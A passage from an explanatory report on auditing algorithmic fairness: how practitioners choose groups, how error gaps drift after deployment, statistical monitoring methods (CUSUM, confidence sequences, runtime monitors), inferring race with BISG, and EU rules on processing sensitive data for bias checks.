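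Madaio and colleagues don't include legal risk in their list of four reasons, but it probably matters more in hiring than in the language products most of their teams were building. The four-fifths rule covers race, sex and ethnic group, so an employer who checks only those groups won't compare disabled applicants with others.

More recent interviews suggest that the difficulties persist. Boufaied, Nguyen and De Souza Santos (2025), in *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle*, interviewed 26 practitioners with experience across 23 countries. Some at first confused fairness with accuracy. Teams often put fairness behind model performance, deadlines and missing features, and documented and tested it inconsistently. With language models, teams must also decide what counts as an error. *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026), based on interviews with 19 people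 who evaluate products built on such models, notes that they must assess aspects of performance that are often hard to define.

All of this evidence is self-reported, and the samples are not random. Holstein and colleagues recruited through personal contacts and approached teams whose products had already had bad press. Many people they contacted declined to take part for fear of publicity or of revealing trade secrets. They warn that their interviewees may be unusually motivated, so the typical team may do less. Interviews also cannot show whether a team checked the groups its product served worst. In the survey, about half of the respondents who answered said their team had never found a fairness problem, but 80% of those suspected that undetected ones might exist. Because the researchers kept companies and products anonymous, nobody can compare these suspicions with measured error rates.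 The interviewees mostly build systems, so their accounts reveal little about how a hospital or a benefits office chooses what to check.

### Groups that teams leave out

A technical director told Holstein and colleagues that people usually think first of traits like ethnicity and gender, but the relevant groups depend on the task. For software that marks essays, for example, the most important division may be between native and non-native speakers. Of the survey respondents asked, 62% said that help in identifying the relevant groups would be very or extremely useful. Workshop participants wanted their companies to issue a standard list of groups that each team could adapt. With a list, a team would at least have to explain why it had skipped a group.

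Language was the clearest gap in what the interviewed teams checked. Teams released products in languages that none of their members spoke, and one participant doubted that designers could know what speakers of a dialect would want. A developer of image-captioning software said the team could not correct the software's errors on Taiwanese celebrities because nobody on the team knew what those celebrities looked like.

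In the interviews' one example about disability, a team whose software identified skills in CVs gave top priority to people who dictate their CVs, because it was already working with the company's accessibility group. This suggests that the priority a disabled group gets can depend on whether a team happens to have an accessibility contact.

Audits leave out intersectional groups mainly because those groups are small. In the simulation by Roy and colleagues, combinations of race and type of insurance had the largest gaps, but the planned significance tests did not include them. The smallest intersectional group had 30 patients. Some groups defined by a single attribute were also too small to compare reliably. The gap between age groups averaged 11 points and was not significant for any of the 16 diseases, but the audit could not have reliably detected a gap below 33 points. Roy and colleagues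 rightly say that such a result is not evidence of equal treatment. An organisation that cannot measure a group's error rate can still follow NIST's advice to document which risks it has not measured.

### Should the people affected help to choose?

Ragnedda and Ruiu argue that affected communities should be able to influence a system's objectives before anyone uses it, rather than only report harm afterwards. O'Neil and Rodolfa and colleagues also want affected people in the discussion. People who bear the errors often know things about the harm that developers do not, such as how long an honest claimant can manage without a payment. They also have a claim to be heard when an organisation decides how many wrong accusations to tolerate. *Reality Check* (2025) describes a process, from a workbook by Britain's Alan Turing Institute, that begins by identifying the groups most likely to suffer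 and then involves them throughout the project.

The objections to consultation are mostly practical. Consultation takes time, and a product manager told Madaio and colleagues that the team was under pressure to release in every language at once. It is also unclear who can speak for a group, and the people affected may disagree. For example, honest claimants and the policyholders who pay for fraud both have an interest in how strict a fraud check is. NIST allows for these concerns by letting the amount of consultation vary with the level of risk, but this also lets an organisation that underestimates the risk consult nobody.

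There is little evidence from actual attempts at participation, and the examples here do not establish whether it leads to a better choice of groups or errors. Holstein and colleagues spoke to a researcher who tested chatbots on eight or ten people at a time and tried to recruit a diverse group, but admitted that they could not represent everybody. If a group makes up 2% of users, a random panel of ten has an 82% chance of including none of its members. About half of the survey respondents said it was very or extremely accurate that their teams often found serious problems only after release, despite user studies. The fraud detection team brought its two opposing sides together, and a member said that work became easier afterwards, but the meeting was not about fairness. Amsterdam consulted stakeholders about Smart Check and still found a new bias in its pilot. *Stakeholder Participation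 for Responsible AI Development* (2025) combines a survey of people working on commercial AI with ten interviews, and its subtitle refers to "disconnects between guidance and current practice".

Rodolfa and colleagues think people will struggle to agree on fairness in the abstract, and suggest showing them the options that preliminary results make possible. In their hypothetical example, the most accurate model is correct for 75% of the people it flags, but the share of wrong flags is 1.3 times as high in one group as in the other. Less accurate models have smaller gaps. The last two columns below are based on the assumption that each model flags equal numbers of people from both groups.

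| Precision | Ratio of wrong flags | Wrong flags, better-served group | Wrong flags, worse-served group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 1.3 | 22% | 28% |
| 73% | 1.2 | 25% | 29% |
| 70% | 1.1 | 29% | 31% |
| 64% | 1 | 36% | 36% |

Someone from the worse-served group who saw only the first two columns might well ask for the last model. With all four columns, they could see that each step towards equality makes wrong flags more common in both groups.

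## Simulations and field data: how to detect a growing error gap after deployment

Once an organisation has chosen its groups and its measure of error, it can check for a gap before launch, but the result applies only to that model and the people it assessed at the time. Afterwards, different patients or applicants arrive, staff change how they record outcomes, and suppliers update their models. These changes can affect one group's errors more than another's. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools*, a paper on hospital and clinic tools, calls this "fairness drift" and asks when it would justify pausing a tool.

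### How error gaps change over time

Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging algorithmic bias*, looked for fairness drift in 1,739,666 operations at American veterans' hospitals. They trained models on 2013 operations to predict death, unplanned readmission and pneumonia within 30 days, then measured the models' errors every quarter from 2014 to 2023. They left one set of models unchanged and recalibrated each model in a second set whenever its predicted risks drifted too far from actual outcomes across all patients.

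At the start, the models were 9 to 12.5 percentage points more accurate for women than for men, but they identified a smaller share of the women than of the men who were readmitted (14 points lower) or developed pneumonia (18 points lower). A single threshold would be expected to produce this pattern, because women had fewer complications and so fewer of them scored above it. Over the ten years, the accuracy gap between women and men widened in all three unchanged models. The pneumonia model's accuracy fell for both Black and white patients, but faster for Black patients.

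Some gaps did not grow. The readmission model got worse overall, but its gaps between Black and white patients stayed about the same. In the pneumonia model, the accuracy gap between men and women widened, but the calibration gap narrowed because calibration worsened for men and held steady for women.

Recalibration brought the accuracy gap between women and men back to near its original size in the readmission model, but it only slowed the gap's growth in the mortality model and made no difference in the pneumonia model. Men had 91% of the operations, so a model fitted to all patients is fitted mostly to men. The study is exploratory and covers many models, measures and groups, so some of the trends may be due to chance. Davis and colleagues built the models themselves, following the design of a public surgical risk calculator, so the results don't show how any model in use affected patients.

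It is also hard to show afterwards that an update narrowed a gap. *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating* (Ceross and Zhu, 2026) compared updated models with the unchanged originals on the same cases. In some examples, the audit correctly indicated that the gap had grown, but its confidence interval often excluded the true size of the change.

An error gap can also change while the model and its outputs stay the same. Cook County, Illinois, taxes homes according to values that it updates every three years, and it has long overvalued cheap homes relative to expensive ones. Liu (2026), in *Fairness Drift*, measured this gap in the suburbs south of Chicago. Under the values set in 2017, the ratio of assessed value to sale price was about 27% lower for a home that sold for twice as much as another. Prices then rose much faster in the cheapest neighbourhoods than in the most expensive ones, and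 the difference shrank to about 23% before the county had changed any of its values.

The machine-learning model that the county introduced in Chicago in 2021 removed about half of the unfairness there. The same model had no detectable effect when it was introduced in the southern suburbs in 2023. The market had already corrected part of the problem, and prices had just stalled in the neighbourhoods where they had been rising fastest, so the new values there were too high. Liu concludes that audits should be timed to changes in the market rather than to fixed dates. This is sensible where prices are public, as they are for homes. A hospital has no such index, but it can monitor changes in its patient population.

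Some measures drift more readily than others. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) covers the case where an outcome becomes more or less common in a group, but people with and without it look the same in the data as before. Suppose a system flags 80% of the sick people in a group and 10% of the healthy ones, and the disease rate in that group doubles from 10% to 20%. The false positive and false negative rates stay the same, but the share of the group that the system flags (the selection rate) rises from 17% to 24%, and precision rises from 47% to 67%. An organisation that monitored only selection rates would get an alarm even though the system treats sick and healthy people as it did before.

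### The monitoring loop

A hospital that wants to catch a growing gap has to repeat the same steps for as long as it uses the system:

1. Log each person's score, group and decision, along with the threshold and the version of the model.
2. Wait for the outcome and add it to the record.
3. At the end of each window, such as a month, calculate every group's error rates and keep the counts behind them.
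4. Compare the gap with a reference.
5. Raise an alarm if the gap exceeds the reference by more than a limit chosen in advance.
6. Investigate the cause before changing the system.

The second step sets the pace. If the outcome is death within 30 days, the hospital can't complete January's figures until early March. Calculating them sooner would distort them, because it learns of a death on the day it happens but has to wait the full 30 days to record a survival. A bank may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays. (Some outcomes and some people's groups never reach the record at all, which calls for different methods.)

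A monitor can compare the current error gap with the gap at launch or with a fixed limit. Comparing with the launch gap detects change, but if that gap was already 15 points, it won't trigger an alarm unless it grows. A fixed limit avoids this problem. The launch gap is also an estimate, so an unusually low figure from the first few months makes later alarms more likely.

An alarm does not identify the cause. A laboratory may have changed its units, one group's patients may have become older, or doctors may have started diagnosing the disease differently. *Which Loans, Not How Many* (2026) notes that a change in the mix of cases can alter standard measures of how well a model ranks people. Pfohl and colleagues recommend reweighting one population to resemble another, a controlled comparison that can help separate such a change from a fault in the model.

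Automatic diagnosis is less dependable. In the simulations behind KAISEN, Roy and colleagues tested a procedure that decides whether a gap comes from bad labels or from the model's reliance on misleading proxies. It was right in all 144 cases where there was at most one cause and the researchers correctly specified which columns were the proxies. When they specified the wrong columns, it reported no material disparity in 36 of 48 runs, although every run had one. In the other 12, it wrongly attributed the disparity to the labels.

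### Eighty-three weeks to detect five points

Suppose a system assesses 1,000 people a week, 10% of them have the outcome, and one group makes up 5% of the total. Each week, then, about five people in the group have the outcome, compared with 95 people outside it. The system misses 15% of those in the group and 10% of the others. The number of people with the outcome that the hospital needs to observe in the group is roughly:

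n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.15 × 0.85 + 0.10 × 0.90 / 19) / 0.05²

The 1.96 comes from a two-sided test with a 5% chance of a false alarm, and the 0.84 from wanting an 80% chance of detecting the gap. The two products measure how much each rate varies by chance, and the second is divided by 19 because there are 19 times as many people with the outcome outside the group. The bottom line is the gap squared. The answer is about 415 people, which takes 83 weeks. By then the system would have missed about 62 people in the group, 21 more than at everyone else's rate. (A common variant of the formula gives 336 people, or 67 weeks, so these figures are only a guide.)

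| Group's share of all cases | False negative rate, group and others | People with the outcome needed in the group | Weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 15% and 10% | 415 | 83 |
| 5% | 20% and 10% | 130 | 26 |
| 5% | 30% and 10% | 43 | 9 |
| 20% | 15% and 10% | 471 | 24 |
| 50% | 15% and 10% | 683 | 14 |

Monitoring can therefore detect a severe drop in performance for a small group within a couple of months, but not a modest decline. When the outcome is rare, a gap in false positive rates is quicker to detect. Each week, about 45 people in the small group do not have the outcome, so the same five-point gap in false positive rates would take just over nine weeks to detect. This check would not reveal harm from missed cases.

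The same shortage of people with the outcome explains why, in the simulations by Roy and colleagues, a larger gap was statistically significant for fewer diseases. A 27-point gap between racial groups was significant for only 11 of 16 diseases, while an 18.5-point gap between people with and without a secure supply of food was significant for all 16. The smallest racial group had about nine patients with the disease, and the smaller food-security group had 123.

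One way to avoid the wait is to test the model on cases whose outcomes are already known. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026) describes an auditor who sends the model cases from a fixed pool, one at a time, until there is enough evidence to decide whether a gap exceeds a tolerated limit. Such a test can quickly show that a supplier's update has made the model worse for a group, but it can't detect changes in the patients because the pool stays the same.

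### Short windows, long windows and many groups

A hospital that calculates error rates weekly will notice a sudden failure sooner than one that does so quarterly, but its figures will be much noisier. With five sick patients a week in the small group, the weekly false negative rate can only be a multiple of 20%. Even if the true rate is 10%, the system will miss at least one patient in 41% of weeks, giving a measured rate of 20% or more. A quarterly rate, based on 65 sick patients, would typically be off by about 4 points, compared with 13 points for a weekly rate, but a failure in the first week of a quarter could go unnoticed for three months.

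As a compromise, the hospital can use overlapping windows, recalculating the rate each week from the previous 13 weeks of data. A large failure then shows up before the quarter ends, but successive figures share most of their patients, so one unlucky week affects 13 figures in a row.

Checking more groups leads to more false alarms. A hospital that tests 20 groups every quarter, with a 5% chance of a false alarm in each test, runs 80 tests a year and can expect four false alarms even if there are no gaps. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one in any quarter is 64%. The simplest correction is to divide the 5% by 20. At this stricter threshold, the hospital would need about 790 people with the outcome in the small group instead of 415, and would have to wait three years for them. Other corrections limit the share of alarms that are false instead of trying to prevent any false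 alarm. They detect more real gaps and suit a hospital that can investigate an occasional false alarm.

### CUSUM: adding up small excesses

A gap that is slightly too large every month may never look alarming in any one month. CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, is a method from factory quality control that adds up the excess from one window to the next. The running total is:

S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + gap − target − slack)

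The target is the gap that the organisation accepts, and the slack is a margin for small fluctuations. The total can't fall below zero, so a long period of small gaps doesn't delay a later alarm. Suppose the target is 0.02, the slack is 0.01 and the alarm level is 0.10. If the gap rises to 0.06, each window adds 0.03 to the total.

| Window after the rise | Gap | Running total | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
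| 1 | 0.06 | 0.03 | No |
| 2 | 0.06 | 0.06 | No |
| 3 | 0.06 | 0.09 | No |
| 4 | 0.06 | 0.12 | Yes |

A gap of 0.04 would take ten windows to reach the alarm level, and a steady gap of 0.03 never would.

The fourth window ends after about a month if windows are weekly, or a year if they are quarterly. If the small group has a false negative rate of 12% and everyone else's is 10%, the gap is 0.02, exactly on target. With weekly windows of five sick patients, this CUSUM would still raise a false alarm about once every five weeks, because two misses in one week are enough to trigger it. With quarterly windows, false alarms would come roughly once every six years, but a real rise in the gap to 0.06 would take about a year to detect. An organisation can keep weekly windows if it raises the alarm level, but this also delays detection.

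Many monitors use the absolute error gap, which doesn't show which group does worse. Random variation always makes this figure larger than zero, so a target of zero would guarantee false alarms in a small group. A better target is one based on the average gap during an initial period when nothing seems to be wrong.

### CUSUM on simulated patients

Roy and colleagues tested a CUSUM on simulated patients. They compared patients with commercial insurance to patients with Medicaid or no insurance, using windows of 1,200 patients. The monitor estimated the usual gap and its variability from eight windows. From the 20th window on, the researchers gradually lowered the scores of sick patients in the Medicaid or uninsured group whom the model had been flagging correctly. They ran the test 48 times, using three sets of random numbers for each of 16 simulated diseases, and tried three alarm levels.

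| Alarm level, in standard deviations of the usual gap | Failures detected, of 48 | Average delay, in windows | False alarms | Windows per false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 41 | 1.5 | 59 | 10 |
| 6 | 40 | 2.5 | 27 | 21 |
| 8 | 38 | 2.9 | 11 | 52 |

A stricter alarm level cut false alarms by four fifths and lost only three detections. However, the average delay excludes failures that the monitor never detected. The simulated failure was severe, eventually lowering scores by 0.9, yet in seven runs the monitor missed it at all three alarm levels. It would presumably miss a subtler decline more often.

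At the middle level, all 27 false alarms came from one set of random numbers, and seven of the eight missed failures came from another. The second set happened to have the noisiest gap during the first eight windows, so the monitor gave it the highest alarm level, and the failure was too small to reach that level. Roy and colleagues conclude that an alarm level chosen for one population may not transfer to another. They advise an organisation to decide how many false alarms it can accept, set the level using its own data, and repeat this when its population changes.

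Three sets of random numbers are too few to show how often this happens, but a standard deviation calculated from only eight windows is very imprecise. The true value could easily be a third lower or twice as high. With quarterly windows, even eight would take two years to collect.

*When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) reports a similar test on 21 combinations of model and dataset, after developers had adjusted the models to reduce their gaps. The CUSUM raised an alarm within two steps for nine combinations, because the adjustment had never brought their gaps below the limit of 0.1. A check on the day of launch would also have found these gaps. For five combinations that had met the limit, the CUSUM raised an alarm seven or eight steps into a simulated decline. It raised no alarm for the other seven, including one whose gap rose from 0.01 to about 0.13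 but did not stay above the limit long enough.

### Confidence sequences: looking as often as you like

An ordinary 95% confidence interval is valid only if the organisation fixes the sample size in advance, as *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) explains. In monitoring, however, staff check the figures repeatedly and act when they see something worrying. If a hospital applies an ordinary 5% test to all its data so far, ten times at equal intervals, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 19%, and it approaches 100% if the hospital keeps testing indefinitely.

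A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one after each new case, with a 95% chance that they all contain the true value. Staff can therefore check the results every day and stop at any time, and the overall risk of a false alarm remains 5%.

Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, explain a closely related test through an imaginary gambler. She suspects that the system misses sick people in group B more often than in group A, and starts with a stake of 1. In each round she takes one sick person from each group and bets part of her wealth:

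new wealth = old wealth × [1 + bet × (miss in B − miss in A)]

A miss counts as 1 and a correct flag as 0. If she bets 20% of her wealth, her wealth grows by 20% when the system misses only the person in B and shrinks by 20% when the system misses only the person in A. Otherwise it stays the same. If there is no gap, the bets are fair, and by Ville's inequality the chance of her wealth ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20. An auditor can therefore update her wealth after every pair and declare a gap as soon as it reaches 20.

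A test that allows checking at any time can take longer to detect a gap than a single planned test. With false negative rates of 15% and 10%, the bettor does best by staking 23% of her wealth each round, and her wealth would reach 20 after about 520 pairs. At five sick people a week in the small group, this takes two years, compared with 83 weeks for the single test. It would take somewhat longer in practice, because the best stake has to be estimated along the way. But if the small group's rate were 30%, her wealth would reach 20 in about ten weeks, while a hospital that had planned a single test would have to wait until week 83.

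Chugg and colleagues compared the betting method with ordinary tests on credit default, US census and health insurance data. Repeating an ordinary test without correction was sometimes faster, but only when it also raised false alarms more than half the time. A corrected version was usually slower than betting. In another test, they switched from a fair model to an unfair one after 400 steps. The false alarm rate for betting stayed within its set limit, while even the corrected version sometimes exceeded its own.

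An organisation can also set a tolerated gap, so that tiny differences don't cause an alarm. The waiting time then depends mainly on 1 / (true gap − tolerated gap)². If the true gap is 5 points, tolerating 2 points makes the wait almost three times as long. The method is guaranteed to detect a gap eventually only if the gap stays open, so it may miss one that closes after a few weeks.

### Runtime monitors

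Computer scientists who check aircraft software while it runs have adapted their tools to measure bias. In *Monitoring of Static Fairness*, Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues (2025) treat a decision system as a source of events with unknown probabilities. In lending, for example, a person from some group applies, the bank grants or refuses the loan, and any borrower repays or defaults. After each event, the monitor updates its estimate of a chosen gap between groups and the estimate's margin of error, without needing access to the model.

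*Algorithmic Fairness: A Runtime Perspective* (Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner, 2025) offers two kinds of guarantee for monitors. A pointwise monitor gives an interval that has, say, a 95% chance of containing the true value at any one moment. A uniform monitor gives a series of intervals, called a confidence sequence, with a 95% chance that all of them contain the true value. The paper points out that a pointwise monitor will almost surely be wrong at some time if it runs forever. An organisation that acts automatically on every alarm should therefore prefer a uniform monitor.

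The uniform guarantee requires much wider intervals. The formulas of Henzinger and colleagues give these margins for a difference between two groups' rates.

| Pairs of people observed | Pointwise margin | Uniform margin |
|---|---|---|
| 415 | 13 points | 29 points |
| 10,000 | 2.7 points | 6.2 points |
| 100,000 | 0.9 points | 2.0 points |

The uniform monitor would need about 15,300 pairs to distinguish a 5-point gap from zero, which would take 59 years for the group with five sick people a week. The formulas require so many pairs because they assume the largest possible variance, and the variance at a false negative rate of 10% is far smaller. They are better suited to a bank with millions of applications than to a hospital monitoring a rare disease.

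Henzinger and colleagues tested their monitors on simulated lending and college admissions. The estimates centred on the true values, and each update took 13 to 54 microseconds on a laptop, so computing time is no obstacle. Monitoring required far more observations when the monitor couldn't observe everything that influenced a decision, such as an applicant's credit score. Bringing the margin of error down to 0.1 would then have taken about 4 billion observations for one measure and about a trillion for the difference in approval rates, which is more loan applications than any bank will receive.

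These monitors are for static systems, whose underlying probabilities stay the same. If the gap grows, the estimate averages the new figures with all the old ones. For example, if a system has no gap for 100 weeks and then a 10-point gap for ten weeks, the average over the whole period is only 0.9 points. Cano and colleagues therefore distinguish the average bias so far from the current bias, and note that estimating more than past outcomes requires assumptions about how the system can change. Without such assumptions, no monitor can give a guaranteed estimate of the long-run average, because even a system that has behaved the same way for years could change at any time.

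### FairMon

*FairMon* (Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2026) presents a free tool of the same name that lets an organisation write its own alarm rules and watch the results on a live chart. The researchers designed its language so that a rule looks much like the definition of the fairness criterion it checks. A user can ask for an alarm whenever two groups' true positive rates differ by more than a set limit, either over all the data or over a sliding window. Rewriting an earlier rule for the COMPAS data in this language shortened it from 30 lines to 13. The rule is long partly because the monitor must wait up to two years for data on whether each defendant reoffended.

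For groups with little data, FairMon can pull an estimate towards an expected value. Suppose the system missed one of two sick people in a group, and the user expects a false negative rate of 10% and gives this as much weight as 20 real cases. The estimate would be (1 + 2) / (2 + 20), or 14%, instead of 50%. This prevents alarms over a single error but can also hide a real problem. If the true rate were 30% and each window had five sick people, the smoothed estimate would average only 14%.

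Baumeister and colleagues also connected the tool to a public database where European law requires large online platforms to record their content moderation decisions. In the Google Play Store's records for December 2025, software made more than 90% of the decisions about Italian and English content every day. For German content, the share often fell below 80% but came close to 100% at weekends, perhaps because German-speaking moderators had the day off.

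This shows that an outsider can monitor a real system by group, which is rare. But the database does not record which decisions were wrong, so a difference in automation is not an error gap. The example rules also compare estimates with a fixed limit without allowing for chance or repeated looks. An organisation could use FairMon to display the data and a CUSUM or a confidence sequence to decide when to act.

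### A proposed standard for hospitals

In *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) propose that hospitals replace occasional manual checks with formal tests that have known error rates. A hospital would first test whether the data have changed since launch and, if so, whether performance has fallen by more than a tolerated amount. If performance has fallen that far, the hospital would look for the groups affected, collect more outcome data on them and recalibrate the model.

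This order is useful because a test for changes in patients' characteristics needs no outcomes, so it can run every day. The hospital has limited capacity to establish outcomes, and does so only when the test detects a change. Dolin and colleagues argue for this approach but list several unsolved problems, including how to test data with many variables and how to find the affected groups when few outcomes are available.

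Testing the inputs first could also miss error gaps between groups. If doctors start to diagnose a disease differently in one group, the patients' recorded characteristics may not change, so the hospital also needs to check outcomes regularly. A test on all patients together is also insensitive to changes in a small group. If a group makes up 5% of patients and its average blood pressure rises by one standard deviation, the average for all patients rises by only a twentieth of that. A hospital that adopts this approach should run the first test separately for each group as well.

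## Monitoring when groups or outcomes are not recorded

Monitoring an error gap requires knowing each person's group and, eventually, the true outcome. Many organisations lack one or both. *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (Osoba, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that LinkedIn knows the race or ethnicity of only about 6% of its American members. American law forbids lenders to discriminate by race, but it also generally stops them from collecting applicants' race for credit cards and car loans. Mortgage lenders are required to collect this information.

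### Asking, linking and testing volunteers

The simplest remedy is to ask people which group they belong to. LinkedIn's 6% comes from a voluntary survey, and members who answer may differ from those who don't. The company tried to correct for this statistically, but the corrected figures reliably showed only the direction of a gap, not its size. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) notes that people in some groups may be more likely than others to have no group on record. It proposes nine things an audit should disclose so that readers can tell real harm from ordinary noise.

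An organisation can also link its records to another dataset through a trusted third party, which matches the two and returns only totals for each group. Airbnb uses an outside partner to measure gaps in booking acceptance. LinkedIn does something similar inside the company, where one team holds estimates of members' race and another holds a model's scores and results. Software matches the encrypted records, adds up the results for each group and decrypts only the totals, so neither team sees a member's identity, race and scores together.

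A third option is to test the system on people who agree to state their traits, as Britain's National Physical Laboratory did with actors and police cadets. The tester then knows each person's group. But volunteers may differ from the people the system normally assesses, and small groups are as hard to measure as in any other sample.

### Inferring race from surname and address

If none of this is possible, an organisation can infer the trait. The usual American method for race is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which combines census data on surnames and neighbourhoods. As Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019), in *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*, recount, a US regulator used it in a case against Ally Bank over car loans, which ended in a $98 million settlement. BISG applies Bayes' rule:

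P(group, given surname and area) = P(group, given surname) × P(area, given group) / the sum of the same product over all groups

Suppose there are only two groups, and 30% of people with a certain surname are Black and 70% are white. One in 5,000 of the country's Black people lives in a certain area, compared with one in 20,000 of its white people (the numbers are invented). For someone with that surname in that area, the probability of being Black is:

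(0.3 / 5,000) / (0.3 / 5,000 + 0.7 / 20,000) = 0.00006 / 0.000095 = 63%

The surname alone suggests that the person is white, but adding the address reverses the guess. The calculation assumes that, within a racial group, surnames are unrelated to where people live. *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (McCartan, Fisher and colleagues, 2023) gives the counterexample of an Asian American called Gupta, who is more likely than other Asian Americans to live in the eastern United States because the census category combines several nationalities.

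In *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026) tested a version of the method that also uses first names. They applied it to 1.85 million North Carolina voters who had stated their race, and the group it rated most likely was correct for 81% of them. The method labelled 91% of white voters as white but only 65% of Black voters as Black, so its own error rate is much higher for Black voters. The paper reports accuracy of 86% for white voters and 74% for Black voters, but these figures are the percentages of "white" and "Black" labels that were correct.

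Newer versions need less data. *ℓBISG* (2026) replaces the census's surname statistics with lists of names typical of each group. It performed as well as standard BISG on voters in Florida and North Carolina. It was also used to predict religious sect in Lebanon, so it may help in countries without American-style census tables.

### How guesses distort a gap

A method can guess most people's race correctly and still badly misestimate a gap between groups, because its mistakes follow a pattern. In *Fairness Under Unawareness*, Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2018) imagine two neighbourhoods. The rich one has 70 people from group A and 30 from group B, and the poor one has 30 from A and 70 from B. An auditor who knows only where people live could label everyone in the rich neighbourhood A and everyone in the poor one B, or could use weights, counting each person in the rich neighbourhood as 70%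 A and 30% B. The first two lenders below are from Chen and colleagues, and the third is another invented example.

| Lender's approvals | True gap in A's favour | Gap using labels | Gap using weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone in the rich area, nobody in the poor one | 40 points | 100 points | 40 points |
| Rich area: 70% of A, 80% of B. Poor area: 20% of A, 30% of B | 10 points | 46 points | 18 points |
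| Rich area: 80% of A, 70% of B. Poor area: 30% of A, 20% of B | 30 points | 54 points | 22 points |

Labelling exaggerates the gap in all three cases because it counts B's approvals in the rich area as A's. Weighting gives the exact gap when the lender approves neighbours from both groups at the same rate. But it understates the gap when the lender favours A's members over their neighbours in B, which is the kind of discrimination an auditor most wants to find.

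Chen and colleagues found the same pattern in about 17 million American mortgage applications that recorded the applicant's race. Labels based on neighbourhood overstated the gaps, and weights understated them. Labelling only people whose group was fairly certain made the overstatement worse. A cut-off of 90% certainty left 63% of applicants unlabelled, compared with 6.5% at 50%. According to *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025), Meta uses the 50% cut-off to check who sees its adverts.

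Depending on the data, guessing people's race can make a measured gap between groups too large or too small, so an auditor can't fix the problem by adding a standard correction. Xin and colleagues gave each voter the average car insurance premium for their postcode, age and sex. When they used guessed race, the gap in premiums between Black and white voters was 29% too large, and the gap between Hispanic and white voters was 6% too small. *STRATA* (2025) cites a study of small-business lending in which such errors biased the measured gap in approvals by up to 43%.

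McCartan and colleagues offer a better method for cases where surnames affect the outcome only through race. Suppose that in one area, lenders approve 52% of applicants with a surname whose bearers are 90% Black, and 68% of applicants with a surname whose bearers are 10% Black. Approval rates differ by 16 points when the probability of being Black differs by 80 points, so the estimated gap between Black and white applicants is 16 / 0.8, or 20 points. The full method combines thousands of surnames in this way. In North Carolina's voter file, the true gap between the shares of Black and white voters registered as Democrats was 54.6 points. The usual weighted estimate was 24.1 points, and the new method gave 48.5.

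The method fails if a loan officer reacts to the name itself. An address can also affect approval for reasons other than race. For such cases, *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* (2025) describes a simpler version that uses only surnames, but its estimates are noisier.

### Putting bounds on the true gap

Kallus and colleagues prove that no amount of this kind of data can determine the true gap without strong assumptions. They therefore calculate the range of gaps that fits the data. The second lender in the table approves 73 of the 100 people in the rich area and 27 of the 100 in the poor one. The rich area has 70 people from A and 30 from B, so between 3 and 30 of its approvals went to B. In the poor area, anywhere from none to all 27 could have gone to B. Group B therefore received between 3 and 57 of the 100 approvals, and the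 true gap could be anywhere from 94 points in A's favour to 14 points in B's.

Better proxies narrow the range. If each neighbourhood were 95% one group and the approval totals were the same, the gap would have to be between 36 and 56 points in A's favour.

In Kallus and colleagues' mortgage data, the ranges based on applicants' county and income were wide and included zero, so an auditor could not tell which group did better. They also studied an algorithm that recommends doses of warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. Using genetic variants as a proxy for race, they found that the algorithm was less likely to recommend a high dose to Asian patients who needed one than to other patients who did. A wide range shows that the organisation needs better data before it decides whether a system is biased.

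### Privacy and European law

Collecting or inferring people's race creates risks of its own. Osoba and colleagues list several, including that someone could identify individuals from supposedly anonymous totals, or that an organisation could later use the data to discriminate. These harms would fall hardest on the people the measurement is supposed to protect. Osoba and colleagues reply that without any measurement, important biases would go undetected. That is a convincing case for some measurement, but it doesn't justify keeping a permanent file of everyone's race, which is why LinkedIn deletes its estimates after each use. Keeping estimates secret also offers limited protection because, as the evaluation of Meta's system points out, anyone who knows a person's surname and postcode can run BISG on them.

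In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits organisations from processing "special categories" of personal data, such as ethnicity and health, unless an exception applies. Health data can include disability, but sex and age are not special categories. One exception covers laws that serve a substantial public interest. Article 10(5) of the AI Act of 2024 relied on this exception to let providers of high-risk systems process such data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. A provider is the organisation that develops a system or has it developed. The permission did not cover deployers, such as an employer that buys a hiring tool.

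In November 2025, the European Commission proposed extending the permission to process sensitive data for bias detection to deployers and to systems that are not high-risk. Mondaq reports that data protection authorities responded in January 2026 that simplifying the Act must not weaken the right to data protection, and that this use of sensitive data was among their main concerns. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a law firm's summary, says that the Commission's draft required only that the processing be "necessary", and that the Council and Parliament restored "strictly necessary".

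The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) deleted Article 10(5) and put the wider permission in a new Article 4a. It sets six conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
- The organisation limits re-use of the data and applies state-of-the-art security.
- Only authorised people have access, under documented controls.
- No other party receives the data or has access to it.
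- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- Its records explain why it needed the data.

An organisation has to satisfy these conditions as well as the GDPR. For deployers and for systems that are not high-risk, the article permits bias checks but does not require them.

The ban on access by other parties seems to rule out linking data through a trusted third party, at least when an organisation relies on this permission and the third party would see the sensitive data. The deletion rule fits a single audit better than continuous monitoring, because an employer that corrects a bias and deletes the data would have to collect it again to check whether the bias had returned.

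### When the outcome is missing

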